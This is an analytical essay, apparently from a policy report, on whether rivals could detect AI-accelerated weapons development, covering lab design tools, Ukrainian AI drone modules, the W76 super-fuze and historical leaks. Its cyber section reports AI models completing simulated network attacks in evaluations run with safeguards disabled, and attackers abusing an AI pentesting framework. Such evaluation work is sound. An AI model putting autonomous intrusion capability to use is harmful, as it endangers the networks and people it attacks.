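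Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies like AI, states may do better to set rules for behaviour than to limit capabilities. Governments would then watch for the effects of an action, such as an attack on a network, and would not need to know which model was behind it. But they acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

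## What can be seen of AI-assisted weapons design before a weapon is tested?

The model that helps an officer choose among existing weapons can also help an engineer design new ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up all later military innovation. Weapons laboratories use more modest tools today and have publicly described some of them. How much warning rivals get of a new weapon depends on how much of the work has to happen in the open rather than on computers.

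### How AI shortens design

Engineers usually design in a loop, in which they propose a shape, simulate how it behaves, study the result and change the shape. Detailed simulations are slow, which limits how many ideas engineers can try. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that runs most of this loop. Lawrence Livermore, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, leads the project. The test problems were fluid instabilities that matter for fusion research.

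One shortcut is a surrogate model, a neural network trained to imitate a simulation. The surrogate in this project produced a result in about 10 milliseconds, roughly 180,000 times faster than the full simulation, which took about 30 minutes. Its average error on designs outside its training data was below 5%. But training it required 1,024 full simulations, or about 512 hours of simulation. In one search, the agents found the best design with fewer than 40 queries. Running full simulations instead would have taken less than 20 hours. A surrogate therefore saves computing only if engineers use it many times.

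Automated search chooses which designs to try next. In another trial, the agents tested 40 designs in two rounds and improved the score they were optimizing by 10% in about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues estimate that a human expert typically needs days for a comparable study, but they did not time an expert. On one problem, though, the agents' runs tended to settle on a good design and miss the best one.

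Models also write code and analyze data. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), the same system took a hand-drawn diagram of a fusion capsule, wrote a complete simulation file and ran thousands of simulations, which produced a new design. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025) describes a model that combined simulations with results from earlier experiments at Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), where lasers compress a small capsule of fuel. Before one experiment, the model estimated a probability above 70% that the fusion energy would exceed the laser energy, and it did. One correct forecast is weak evidence of reliability, because a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

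Hardly any of this work would be visible from outside. The largest trial that Menon and colleagues describe involved about 1,800 simulations of 10 to 15 minutes each. If each simulation used one node of Livermore's Tuolumne supercomputer, which has 1,152 nodes, the machine could have run them all in about half an hour. The agents used two general-purpose OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.4, so the laboratory did not have to train a new one.

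### Measured gains and announcements

Menon and colleagues reported measurements, though on narrow problems. Most other public claims about AI in weapons work are announcements. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, and listed studies of ageing plutonium among its uses. The laboratory gave no figure for how much the model had helped. OpenAI's chief product officer predicted that work that once took years could happen in months.

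Venado also shows that a supercomputer's change of purpose may leave few visible signs. Researchers used it in its first year to study materials, disease and the energy grid. Los Alamos then moved it to the classified network, and the public knows this because the laboratory announced it. Its 2,560 main chips are from the same Nvidia generation as the H100, so the machine is only slightly larger than the cluster that trained DeepSeek V3.

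The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US weapons laboratories, says that Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle designed with the help of AI, was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. These figures are hard to interpret because the project combined AI with supercomputers and additive manufacturing, also called 3D printing, and the claim does not separate their contributions. A test vehicle may also be easier to build than a weapon that has to work after decades in storage. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the project reached flight testing, so the claim is based on more than a computer design. NNSA also quoted its administrator on reducing discovery "from months to minutes", but he was describing a hope for supercomputers that the laboratories and their suppliers were still developing.

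Budgets can show that a government intends to design weapons faster without revealing anything about the designs. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) used legislation and budget documents to show that NNSA was taking steps to design and produce new nuclear weapons more quickly. The agency had asked Congress for $32.8 billion to fund all its work in fiscal year 2027.

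China does not publish weapons budgets in this detail, but its scientists publish research. Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has close ties to the defence industry, have published work on using neural networks to predict airflow. Such papers show that the skills exist, but they are an ambiguous sign because the methods apply to airliners and wind turbines as well as missiles, and a published method may never have been used on a weapon.

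### Why simulation does not remove testing

If states trusted computer designs enough to skip testing, rivals would lose one of their best warnings. Few engineers would trust them that much, partly because models are least reliable where they have no data. Menon and colleagues caution that their surrogate model may perform poorly on designs unlike those it learned from, and recommend checking the most promising designs with full simulations. Those simulations also depend on assumptions about physics and on past measurements, which become less useful the more a weapon differs from its predecessors.

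The X-62A, a modified US F-16 fighter that AI software can fly, shows what happens when software moves from simulation to real flight. In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced pilot in a simulated dogfight, and in December 2022 AI agents began flying the real aircraft. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or about 4,800 per flight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that developers could update the agents and fly them again within hours, but these updates depended on data from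 real flights.

Materials and manufacturing vary too. When NIF repeated an experiment in April 2025 with the same capsule design, the energy released rose from 5 megajoules to 8.6. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan* describes a search for designs that perform consistently even when capsules and laser pulses are imperfect. But the researchers estimate this variation from past experiments, so a design that needs new materials or a new production method would need new experiments.

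Commanders and crews also want proof before they rely on a weapon. Researchers in the X-62A programme put pilots in sensor-equipped jet trainers and measured their physical responses to learn whether the pilots trusted an AI agent to fight while they managed the wider battle. A simulation can't replace this kind of evidence about how people behave.

Governments have occasionally skipped a full test. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had never been tested as a complete weapon, because its designers were confident that it would work. They were less sure of the plutonium bomb, so they tested that design before using it. A government that was very confident in its simulations or feared an imminent war might take a similar risk.

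As long as testing and production remain necessary, they limit how much time AI can save. Suppose a weapon takes four years to design, two to test and three to produce. If AI makes the design work seven times faster, the programme shrinks from nine years to about 5.6, and the last five years look the same as before. Rivals who first notice the weapon during testing have as long to respond as they would without AI, but they can no longer use the usual design time to predict when testing will begin.

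### Which tests are visible?

Large outdoor tests are hard to miss. Infrared satellites can detect the exhaust of a long-range missile, and governments often warn ships and aircraft beforehand to avoid the area. The monitoring network set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. A visible test may still be ambiguous. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle, but the Chinese foreign ministry said the flight had been a routine test of a reusable spacecraft.

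Laboratory tests are much less visible. On 1 October 2025, Livermore exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to neutrons from a fusion experiment at NIF, to study how US weapons would withstand a nuclear attack. The samples were in sealed containers inside the building, and the public knows about the experiment because the laboratory described it in its annual report. Scientific American describes a facility at Los Alamos where giant X-ray machines film mock materials as they implode. Rivals know where such buildings are, but they would struggle to learn the results of a particular experiment.

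The X-62A falls between the two. An observer near Edwards Air Force Base in California could have seen an F-16 take off with a pilot on board and manoeuvre against another F-16, as fighters do in ordinary training. The team sometimes uploaded new software during a flight, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), but nobody on the ground could have seen the change. The officials who described the programme declined to say how often the AI had beaten the human pilot. An observer would therefore have learned that something was under test, but probably not that AI was flying or how well it fought.

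Fewer tests could be a sign that simulation has improved, but there are many other possible explanations, such as a lack of money, technical problems or a move to indoor testing. If test flights fell sharply in 40% of software-driven breakouts and in 25% of other cases, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6, and a sharp fall would raise an initial 5% probability of a breakout only to about 8%. A lack of explosive tests also doesn't mean that weapons work has stopped. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that the United States maintains its nuclear weapons without relying on such tests.

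Missing tests can also mislead an analyst. DARPA had planned a phase of the AI dogfighting programme with smaller aircraft, but skipped it because the X-62A let the team go straight to a full-sized jet, which saved a year or more. A foreign analyst waiting for the smaller aircraft to fly might have concluded that the programme was late when it was ahead. A new missile entering service after five flights, when its predecessors had needed twenty, would be a more informative sign, but it would come too late to be of much use as a warning.

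### Cyber tools need almost no physical step

Developers of a cyber tool can test it on a simulated network running on ordinary servers. The best public measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The table combines the April 2026 results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* with later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

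| Model | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete attack, average of 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Complete in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly all of the simulation |

Ten attempts per version are too few to prove that Mythos Preview improved on this test. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get six or more by luck about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before. AISI concluded that capability can jump without the release of a new model, so a foreign government that tracked only product launches could have missed the improvement.

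AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI misjudged the timing this badly despite having direct access to the models, so a foreign government without access would probably find such progress even harder to predict.

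These results do not show that the models could defeat a real, well-defended organisation. Neither simulation had human defenders. In the harder one, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

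The work needs very little hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, processed 73.1 million pieces of text and cost $168. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it is ten times as large as DeepSeek V3, the run took about 5 × 10^19 operations. Ten H100s running at 10% of their rated speed could do that in 15.4 hours. The container of chips described earlier holds ten times as many.

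Some preparation for an attack reaches the outside world. AISI points out that a real attacker would have to get into the network first and avoid or outpace its security staff. Attempts to get in may leave traces in the target's records, but criminals probe large networks all the time, so a probe seldom shows that a state has a powerful new tool.

Even an actual attack may not quickly reveal the tool behind it. ARTEX, an AI-driven program for testing network security, appeared openly online in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had been using it since at least August and that the FBI published a notice about it on 13 November. News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) reports that state-aligned hackers were among the users. Victims and investigators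 may have recognised the tool well before the public notice. But ARTEX should have been easier to recognise than most state tools, because anyone could study it, many groups used it and its traffic was noisy. Investigators might take much longer to recognise a private tool that a state used against a few targets.

Identifying the model would not necessarily identify the attacker either. The FBI found that DeepSeek's models were the most common in the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, but hackers in any country can download DeepSeek's models.

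States also have less reason to show off a cyber tool than a missile. A missile test can deter a rival, whereas demonstrating a cyber tool may prompt the rival to fix the weaknesses it exploits. Unless a company or an insider discloses the capability, the first evidence of it may be the damage it causes. Governments can estimate a minimum for a rival's capabilities, though not an upper limit, because it is reasonable to assume that a competent rival can do at least what models with freely downloadable weights can. The Decoder reports that these models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on the 32-step attack.

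### The first step an outsider could see

Electronic-warfare software controls equipment that detects, jams or deceives radars and radios. An update can change how a jammer behaves without changing how it looks, and engineers can do much of the testing in shielded rooms. Outsiders would probably get their first direct evidence when the jammer transmits outdoors, if a receiver is close enough to record the signal. The recording would reveal an improvement only if the new signal differed from earlier ones.

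Guidance software, which steers a missile or drone, usually has to be tested in flight. Observers may see the flight, but an updated missile can look exactly like the old one. They might notice the improvement only after several flights, or when the missile hits targets that earlier versions missed. A new physical weapon is easier to notice because its shape, exhaust or explosion may be unfamiliar, and purchases of unusual materials or test equipment may be discovered before the first test.

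| Capability | Work that usually stays out of sight | First step an outsider could see | What might remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Development and trials on simulated networks | Disclosure, or an intrusion into a real network | Who is responsible, and whether AI did the work |
| Electronic-warfare software | Coding, simulation and indoor tests | Transmissions during an outdoor trial or exercise | Whether the software is new |
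| Guidance software | Simulation and bench tests | Test flights | How much the software has improved |
| New physical weapons | Computer design and laboratory tests | Unusual purchases or construction, then flights or explosions | The weapon's purpose, and how much AI contributed |

This order is inferred from how the technologies work, because no public record compares how early intelligence services noticed each kind of programme. Individual cases could reverse it. An informant inside a cyber unit might expose a new tool months before anyone used it, and a missile programme with no informant could stay hidden until its first launch.

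## Which steps of fielding would expose a software advantage?

After a weapon passes its tests, the armed forces still have to connect it to their sensors and other weapons, approve it, produce and distribute it, train people to use it, and work out how to fight with it. For a new missile or aircraft, these steps usually take years and produce plenty of visible signs. Software can go through them much faster. Some of the best public evidence of how fast comes from Ukraine, where companies have been adding AI to cheap drones during the war.

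### From a working module to a unit that can use it

Most of the drones Ukraine makes are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts the link just before the drone reaches its target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that mostly covers the war up to the end of 2024, describes the modules Ukrainian companies built in response. Each is about the size of a bar of soap and contains a small computer and sometimes a camera. The pilot chooses a target, and the module steers the drone the rest of the way even if the link fails.

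The times in the table come from the study and cover these modules and related systems. The last two columns are judgements based on how each step works.

| Step | Time in Ukraine | What an outsider could see | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to sensors and weapons | Several weeks to a month for a new drone model | Very little | Yes for code, less for wiring and balance |
| Certification | No average given, but 140 drone systems approved in nine months | Approvals, if the state announces them | Yes for paperwork, less for field trials |
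| Production | No figure given | Price lists, orders for parts, wreckage | Only slightly |
| Distribution | Remote for software, longer for modules | Deliveries of modules, but not of software | Not much |
| Troop training | 30 minutes to one day | Courses at drone schools | It already has |
| Exercises | Months from delivery to trial in one case | Flights, jamming, unusual units | Partly, through simulation |
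| Doctrine | Still no written strategy | Manuals, new units, new tactics | Yes for drafting, less for winning commanders' trust |

Connecting a module to a drone takes manual work that would not be visible outside a workshop. The company ZIR System has ready-made settings for standard quadcopters but still adjusts each new model by hand, and makers of fixed-wing drones have to work out the weight balance and camera position themselves. The Ukrainian military also increasingly requires drones to send their data to shared systems such as Delta, a digital map that commanders use to follow the battle. A foreign government could learn of that requirement fairly easily, because many companies have to meet it, but would not learn from it how good any one drone's software was.

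Certification shows that a product exists and that a ministry trusts it enough to buy it. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has certified The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module and that about 20 brigades use it. The module hit its target in all ten early trial launches. That result isn't conclusive, because a module that worked only 75% of the time would still hit ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

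Production leaves more evidence, most of it written. *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* (Litnarovych) reports that in September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy and The Fourth Law announced mass production of a drone with the TFL-1 module as standard. Defence Matters reports the companies' claim that the module produces two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money, and notes that nobody has published independent test data. Satellite photographs of the factory would probably not show the change. Russian troops could learn more from a crashed drone, but CSIS found that encryption makes the software much harder to copy than the hardware, which an adversary can reproduce in weeks.

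AI has also made training less visible. Learning to fly an ordinary FPV drone takes extensive practice, but soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in a day or less. A foreign analyst who judged a drone force by the size of its flying schools would therefore underestimate its strength.

Exercises are easier to notice. In 2024 the US company Shield AI demonstrated a reconnaissance drone in Ukraine, a few months after delivering the first batch. Seven powerful jammers ran at once on a test range, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver could have detected them. But an exercise or operation can also mislead observers. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines by remote control, but an observer might have mistaken the attack for a breakthrough in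 autonomy.

Doctrine, the agreed way of fighting with a weapon, usually changes slowly, so it may be a late sign of a software advantage. Ukraine's commanders already buy equipment with the aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat but have not made that a formal strategy, so an analyst who waited for written doctrine would have missed the change.

A state could skip the visible exercises and keep the new software from its own troops until a war began. But Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to perform badly if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. This matters more for software that changes how commanders make decisions than for a guidance update that the crew hardly notices.

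### The stock of hardware sets the ceiling

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. If an army with 10,000 drones raised its hit rate from 15% to 75%, it could expect 7,500 hits instead of 1,500. A rival could count those drones perfectly and still miss the improvement, because the army would have 10,000 drones before and after.

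The count is still useful because it limits how much the software can add. If each drone can hit only one target, then:

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ current hit rate

Software can't give the army more drones or bigger explosive charges, but it can raise the hit rate. At a hit rate of 15%, perfect software could multiply the number of hits by at most 6.7. The best pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so for them the limit is between 2 and 3.3. Better software therefore adds most where the existing force performs badly, so a rival that looks weak on today's results may have the most room to improve.

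The hit rates are uncertain because they come from interviews with officials and with manufacturers that have products to sell, and no controlled trial supports them. According to the study, the drones hit within a "reasonable radius", so one may strike a tank without destroying it. Euromaidan Press reported during the fourth year of the war that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet reliably hit moving targets, although some manufacturers advertised that theirs could.

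Hardware can also prevent a software fix. When the US company Skydio sent its X2 drones to Ukraine, Russian jammers defeated them because the drones' radios used fixed frequencies. Skydio responded with a new model, the X10D, which can resist jamming. A foreign observer could have noticed the new aircraft.

### Updates to weapons already in service

Once a weapon has a computer and suitable sensors, its owner can improve it without building anything. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to listen for drones and cruise missiles over about 20,000 square kilometres. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings. It then retrains the model and updates every station remotely, without replacing the microphones or the shoebox-sized computers behind them.

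Weapons can improve in the same way. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI-Guided Drones Revolutionize Modern Warfare* (2024) reports a claim by the head of the software company Auterion that its Skynode system increased the range at which a drone could engage a target from about 500 to 1,000 metres between spring and summer. Auterion has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible, since CSIS found that the range of target recognition more generally had improved from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

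Russia may have done something similar with a much larger weapon. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russian ballistic missiles in August 2025 but only 6% in September. The missiles now dived steeply or manoeuvred at the end of their flight, which confused Ukraine's US-made Patriot interceptors. According to The Public, which relayed the same report, a Western official said the fall in interceptions was the first sign of the modification. If so, observers learned of the change only after the modified missiles were in use.

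Several reports attributed the change to new software. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, compared that account with other explanations and did not reach a firm conclusion. One possibility is that Russia was firing the Iskander missile on a higher path. A missile that falls from a greater height arrives faster, and the force it can use to turn grows with the square of its speed. The higher path shortens the missile's range, but many recent targets were within 150–200 kilometres of Russian-held territory. Changing the path might need little or no new software, because most missiles can already fly several paths. Better decoys would fit the reports of a software upgrade more closely, but RUSI found no concrete evidence of them.

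The fall may also have been partly chance. Ukraine often stops either most of the missiles in an attack or none. By RUSI's count, it stopped 67 of 179 missiles between June and September 2025, 52 of them in six engagements. A month without such an engagement would look like a collapse even if Russia had changed nothing. RUSI's average for those four months is also 37%, which is hard to reconcile with a report that the rate only reached 37% in August and then dropped to 6%. Ukraine had the wreckage, the radar data and a strong reason to investigate, but outside specialists still couldn't establish whether an update was responsible. A rival observing the same missiles on their launchers in peacetime would have much less evidence.

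### The super-fuze: more power from the same warheads

Nuclear weapons offer a better-documented example of a small change that made an existing stockpile more effective. From 2009 the US Navy received W76-1 submarine warheads with a new fuze, the device that controls when a warhead explodes. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) calls it a "super-fuze". Neither the accuracy of the missiles nor the size of the explosion increased.

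The old fuze exploded the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead that flew slightly too far would pass over a missile silo and explode beyond it. The new fuze measures its altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before air resistance has slowed the warhead much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it above the silo instead of beyond it. Planners also aim slightly beyond the target so that more of the errors are overshoots, which the fuze can correct.

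Kristensen and colleagues calculate that one warhead with the new fuze has a probability of about 0.86 of destroying a silo built to withstand 10,000 pounds per square inch. With the old fuze, roughly half of the warheads would have landed close enough. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the chance that n of them destroy a silo is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for a single warhead. The table applies this formula to the 136 Russian missile silos that existed at the time.

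| | Old fuze (p = 0.5) | New fuze (p = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two warheads destroy a silo | 75% | 98% |
| Silos expected to survive two warheads each | 34 | About 3 |
| Warheads per silo for a 98% chance | 6 | 2 |
| Warheads for all 136 silos | 816 | 272 |

The Navy had about 506 of these warheads on its submarines. That would not have been enough to threaten every silo with near certainty using the old fuze, but little more than half of them would be enough with the new one. By the article's estimate, the share of US submarine warheads able to destroy such hard targets rose from about 20% to 100% in a decade. An inspector who only counted warheads would not have detected this change.

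The article's main claim, that the fuze triples the killing power of these warheads, depends on how one measures killing power. Three old warheads have about the same chance of destroying one silo as a single new one (0.875 against 0.86). But if the Navy fired one warhead at each of the 136 silos, it would expect to destroy 117 with new warheads and 68 with old ones, an increase of only about 70%.

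Jim Cooper and Doug Lamborn, two members of Congress who oversaw nuclear forces, rejected a Washington Post article's claim that the fuzes would roughly double the power of the US arsenal against hard targets. In Defense One's *Let's Correct a Misperception About Nuclear Modernization* (2022), they wrote that the Pentagon had told them the fuzes affected reliability far more than performance. They also argued that doubling US nuclear capability would take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

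The first argument conflicts with the government's own documents. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) found that the Pentagon, in its budget papers for 2016, credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability". In 1997 the admiral in charge of the programme had written that the new fuze would bring a significant improvement. The second argument is weak because the point in dispute is whether a cheap component can have a large effect. It is reasonable to accept that the fuze improved performance, but the exact factor is an outside estimate that no public test data confirm.

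The upgrade was hardly secret. A government study discussed it in 1994, the Navy planned five flight tests for 2001 to 2008, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze, Big Effect* described its purpose before the first delivery. Meanwhile, British ministers denied that the same fuze would make British warheads more capable. At least some Russian specialists understood the change, since the Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization* explains that the fuzes let existing warheads destroy hard targets without any change in their accuracy or yield.

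The fuze was a physical part that took about 15 years to get from study to delivery, and factories then had to make more than a thousand of them. A software update would need none of that. But the case also shows that a large change in what a weapon can do may require only a small change to the weapon.

### When would a state show its advantage?

A state may reveal an advantage on purpose. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, *International Security*, winter 2019/20) studies what it calls clandestine capabilities, which depend on secrecy to work. For example, a way into an enemy's network may stop working within hours of the enemy learning about it, while a tank would still function. A clandestine capability cannot deter a rival who doesn't know it exists, but revealing it may allow the rival to counter it.

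*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example of how disclosure can weaken a military advantage. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring then told the Soviet Union, which took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain part of that ability.

Earlier scholars mostly expected states to keep such capabilities hidden. Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it once lost and if the rival may be unable to respond well. In 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet Union would have found it slow and expensive to change its procedures.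 By contrast, the United States allegedly hid CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme meant to disrupt Soviet command systems, because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The evidence for that programme comes from East German intelligence.

There is more reason to show Ukraine's drone modules than to hide them. Several companies make them, and Russia can't defeat them simply by jamming the pilot's link. The companies also want customers, so they publish names, prices and hit rates. A country that found a flaw in a rival's missile software would have reason to keep it secret, because the rival could repair it once warned.

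If a powerful AI model can find new flaws faster than a rival repairs old ones, a state could reveal one flaw to prove its strength and use the model to find a replacement. The model itself would still be worth hiding, since the rival might steal it, copy the approach or speed up its own programme.

Simply announcing the advantage might not work either. Green and Long expect a rival to disbelieve a claim that comes without proof, and an updated missile that looks exactly like the old one offers very little proof. Holmes adds that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union knew of the threat, but the agency saw no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter it.

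A government that chooses to reveal a software advantage may do so at a bad time for its rival. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons states may disclose secret capabilities in a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A rival that learned of the advantage during a crisis would have little time to respond.

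These incentives also distort the public record, which covers many drone modules, because their makers wanted attention, but few secret updates. The Ukrainian cases show how quickly software can reach a force, but they probably exaggerate how often outsiders would hear about it.

### How much warning does slow adoption give?

Optimists expect armed forces to adopt new technology slowly enough that a rival will see the change coming even if it missed the research. Ukraine's experience partly supports this. In 2024 its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones the country built that year. A Slovak volunteer who served with a first-person-view (FPV) drone team in late 2024 and early 2025 was disillusioned because jamming still defeated so many of its drones.

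Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *The Fourth Law*, reports that after mass production began in September 2025, the company's founder expected most frontline drones to carry similar systems within six to nine months. No public count shows whether that happened. But Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, wrote in July that AI guidance had begun spreading to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025. Longer-range drones with AI guidance began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys in spring 2026. So even an army at war, with cheap modules and strong reasons to hurry, took one to two years to go from the first sizeable purchase to widespread use.

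Most of that time went into physical work. Factories had to make the modules, and drone makers had to fit small computers and sometimes replace analogue cameras with digital ones. A rival could have followed this stage through announcements and captured drones, and Russia presumably did. The next improvement to the same drones might need only new software.

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude supports the same conclusion. The Maven targeting system already had its users, data links and classified networks, so Palantir could change the model inside it. If Palantir's technology chief is right, the change came within about seven months of the dispute with Anthropic. Foreign governments could see that the Pentagon was adopting AI, but not when it switched to a better model.

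Slow adoption therefore gives useful warning while a force is still acquiring computers, sensors and data links, but much less afterwards. At that point, Zvook's week of data collection may be a better guide to the pace of change than the two years it took to equip the drones. The shorter time applies only to improvements that the installed hardware can support and that users need little practice to exploit. Software that allowed hundreds of drones to fight as a coordinated swarm would probably still require new tactics and visible exercises, and CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms in Ukraine.

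Analysts can at least watch for the hardware that makes later updates possible. A fleet of drones with onboard computers, good cameras and secure links has more room for sudden improvement than an equally large fleet without them. This sign is also ambiguous, because armed forces have ordinary reasons to buy such equipment, including maintenance and resistance to jamming. A state could install it years before it had any software worth hiding. A rival that saw the equipment arrive would learn that a rapid upgrade was possible, but not whether or when it had happened.

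## How else could a hidden programme come to light?

An outsider who cannot see a software upgrade may still learn about it from people and documents. Secret weapons programmes have come to light because scientists stopped publishing, an insider defected, a spy copied a report, or analysts pieced together details that were already public. None of this depends on satellite images or power readings, so it could expose even a programme that leaves few physical traces. However, AI developers publish less about their methods than earlier scientists did and may need far fewer people, though a spy can copy what they make much more easily.

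### When scientists stop publishing

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. Physicists had published dozens of papers on fission in 1939, so the silence suggested that governments had made the work secret to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

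Flyorov was right about the Americans, but his influence on Stalin is uncertain. *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, points out that Soviet intelligence had also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee judged an atomic bomb feasible. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes this to both his scientists and the intelligence reports.

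The silence was also a poor guide to progress, because papers were missing in the same way from a country that was about to succeed and from one that was not. Flyorov concluded that Germany was working on a bomb too, and it did have a nuclear project. But when he and other Soviet scientists went to Germany in 1945 to study it, they found that it had not advanced very far.

Flyorov could learn something from silence because physicists normally published quickly, but leading AI laboratories often don't. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training method and data, citing competition as one reason. Suppose that 90% of secret military programmes publish nothing about their methods, and that 80% of ordinary commercial laboratories don't either. If we initially put the chance that a laboratory is running a secret military programme at 5%, its silence would raise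 that only to about 5.6%.

It would be more informative if a laboratory that has regularly described its methods, such as DeepSeek, suddenly stopped, because an analyst could compare the silence with its past practice. If such a change occurred in 60% of secret programmes and 10% of ordinary companies, seeing it would raise the same 5% estimate to about 24%. The company might still have an innocent motive, such as protecting a commercial lead. The change would also be hard to notice if the laboratory stopped publishing only one line of research.

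### Defectors and leaks

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Two years later it created Biopreparat, an agency that ran a biological weapons programme behind a civilian front and employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme ten times larger than they had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of Biopreparat's most senior scientists, confirmed this after he defected to the United States in 1992.

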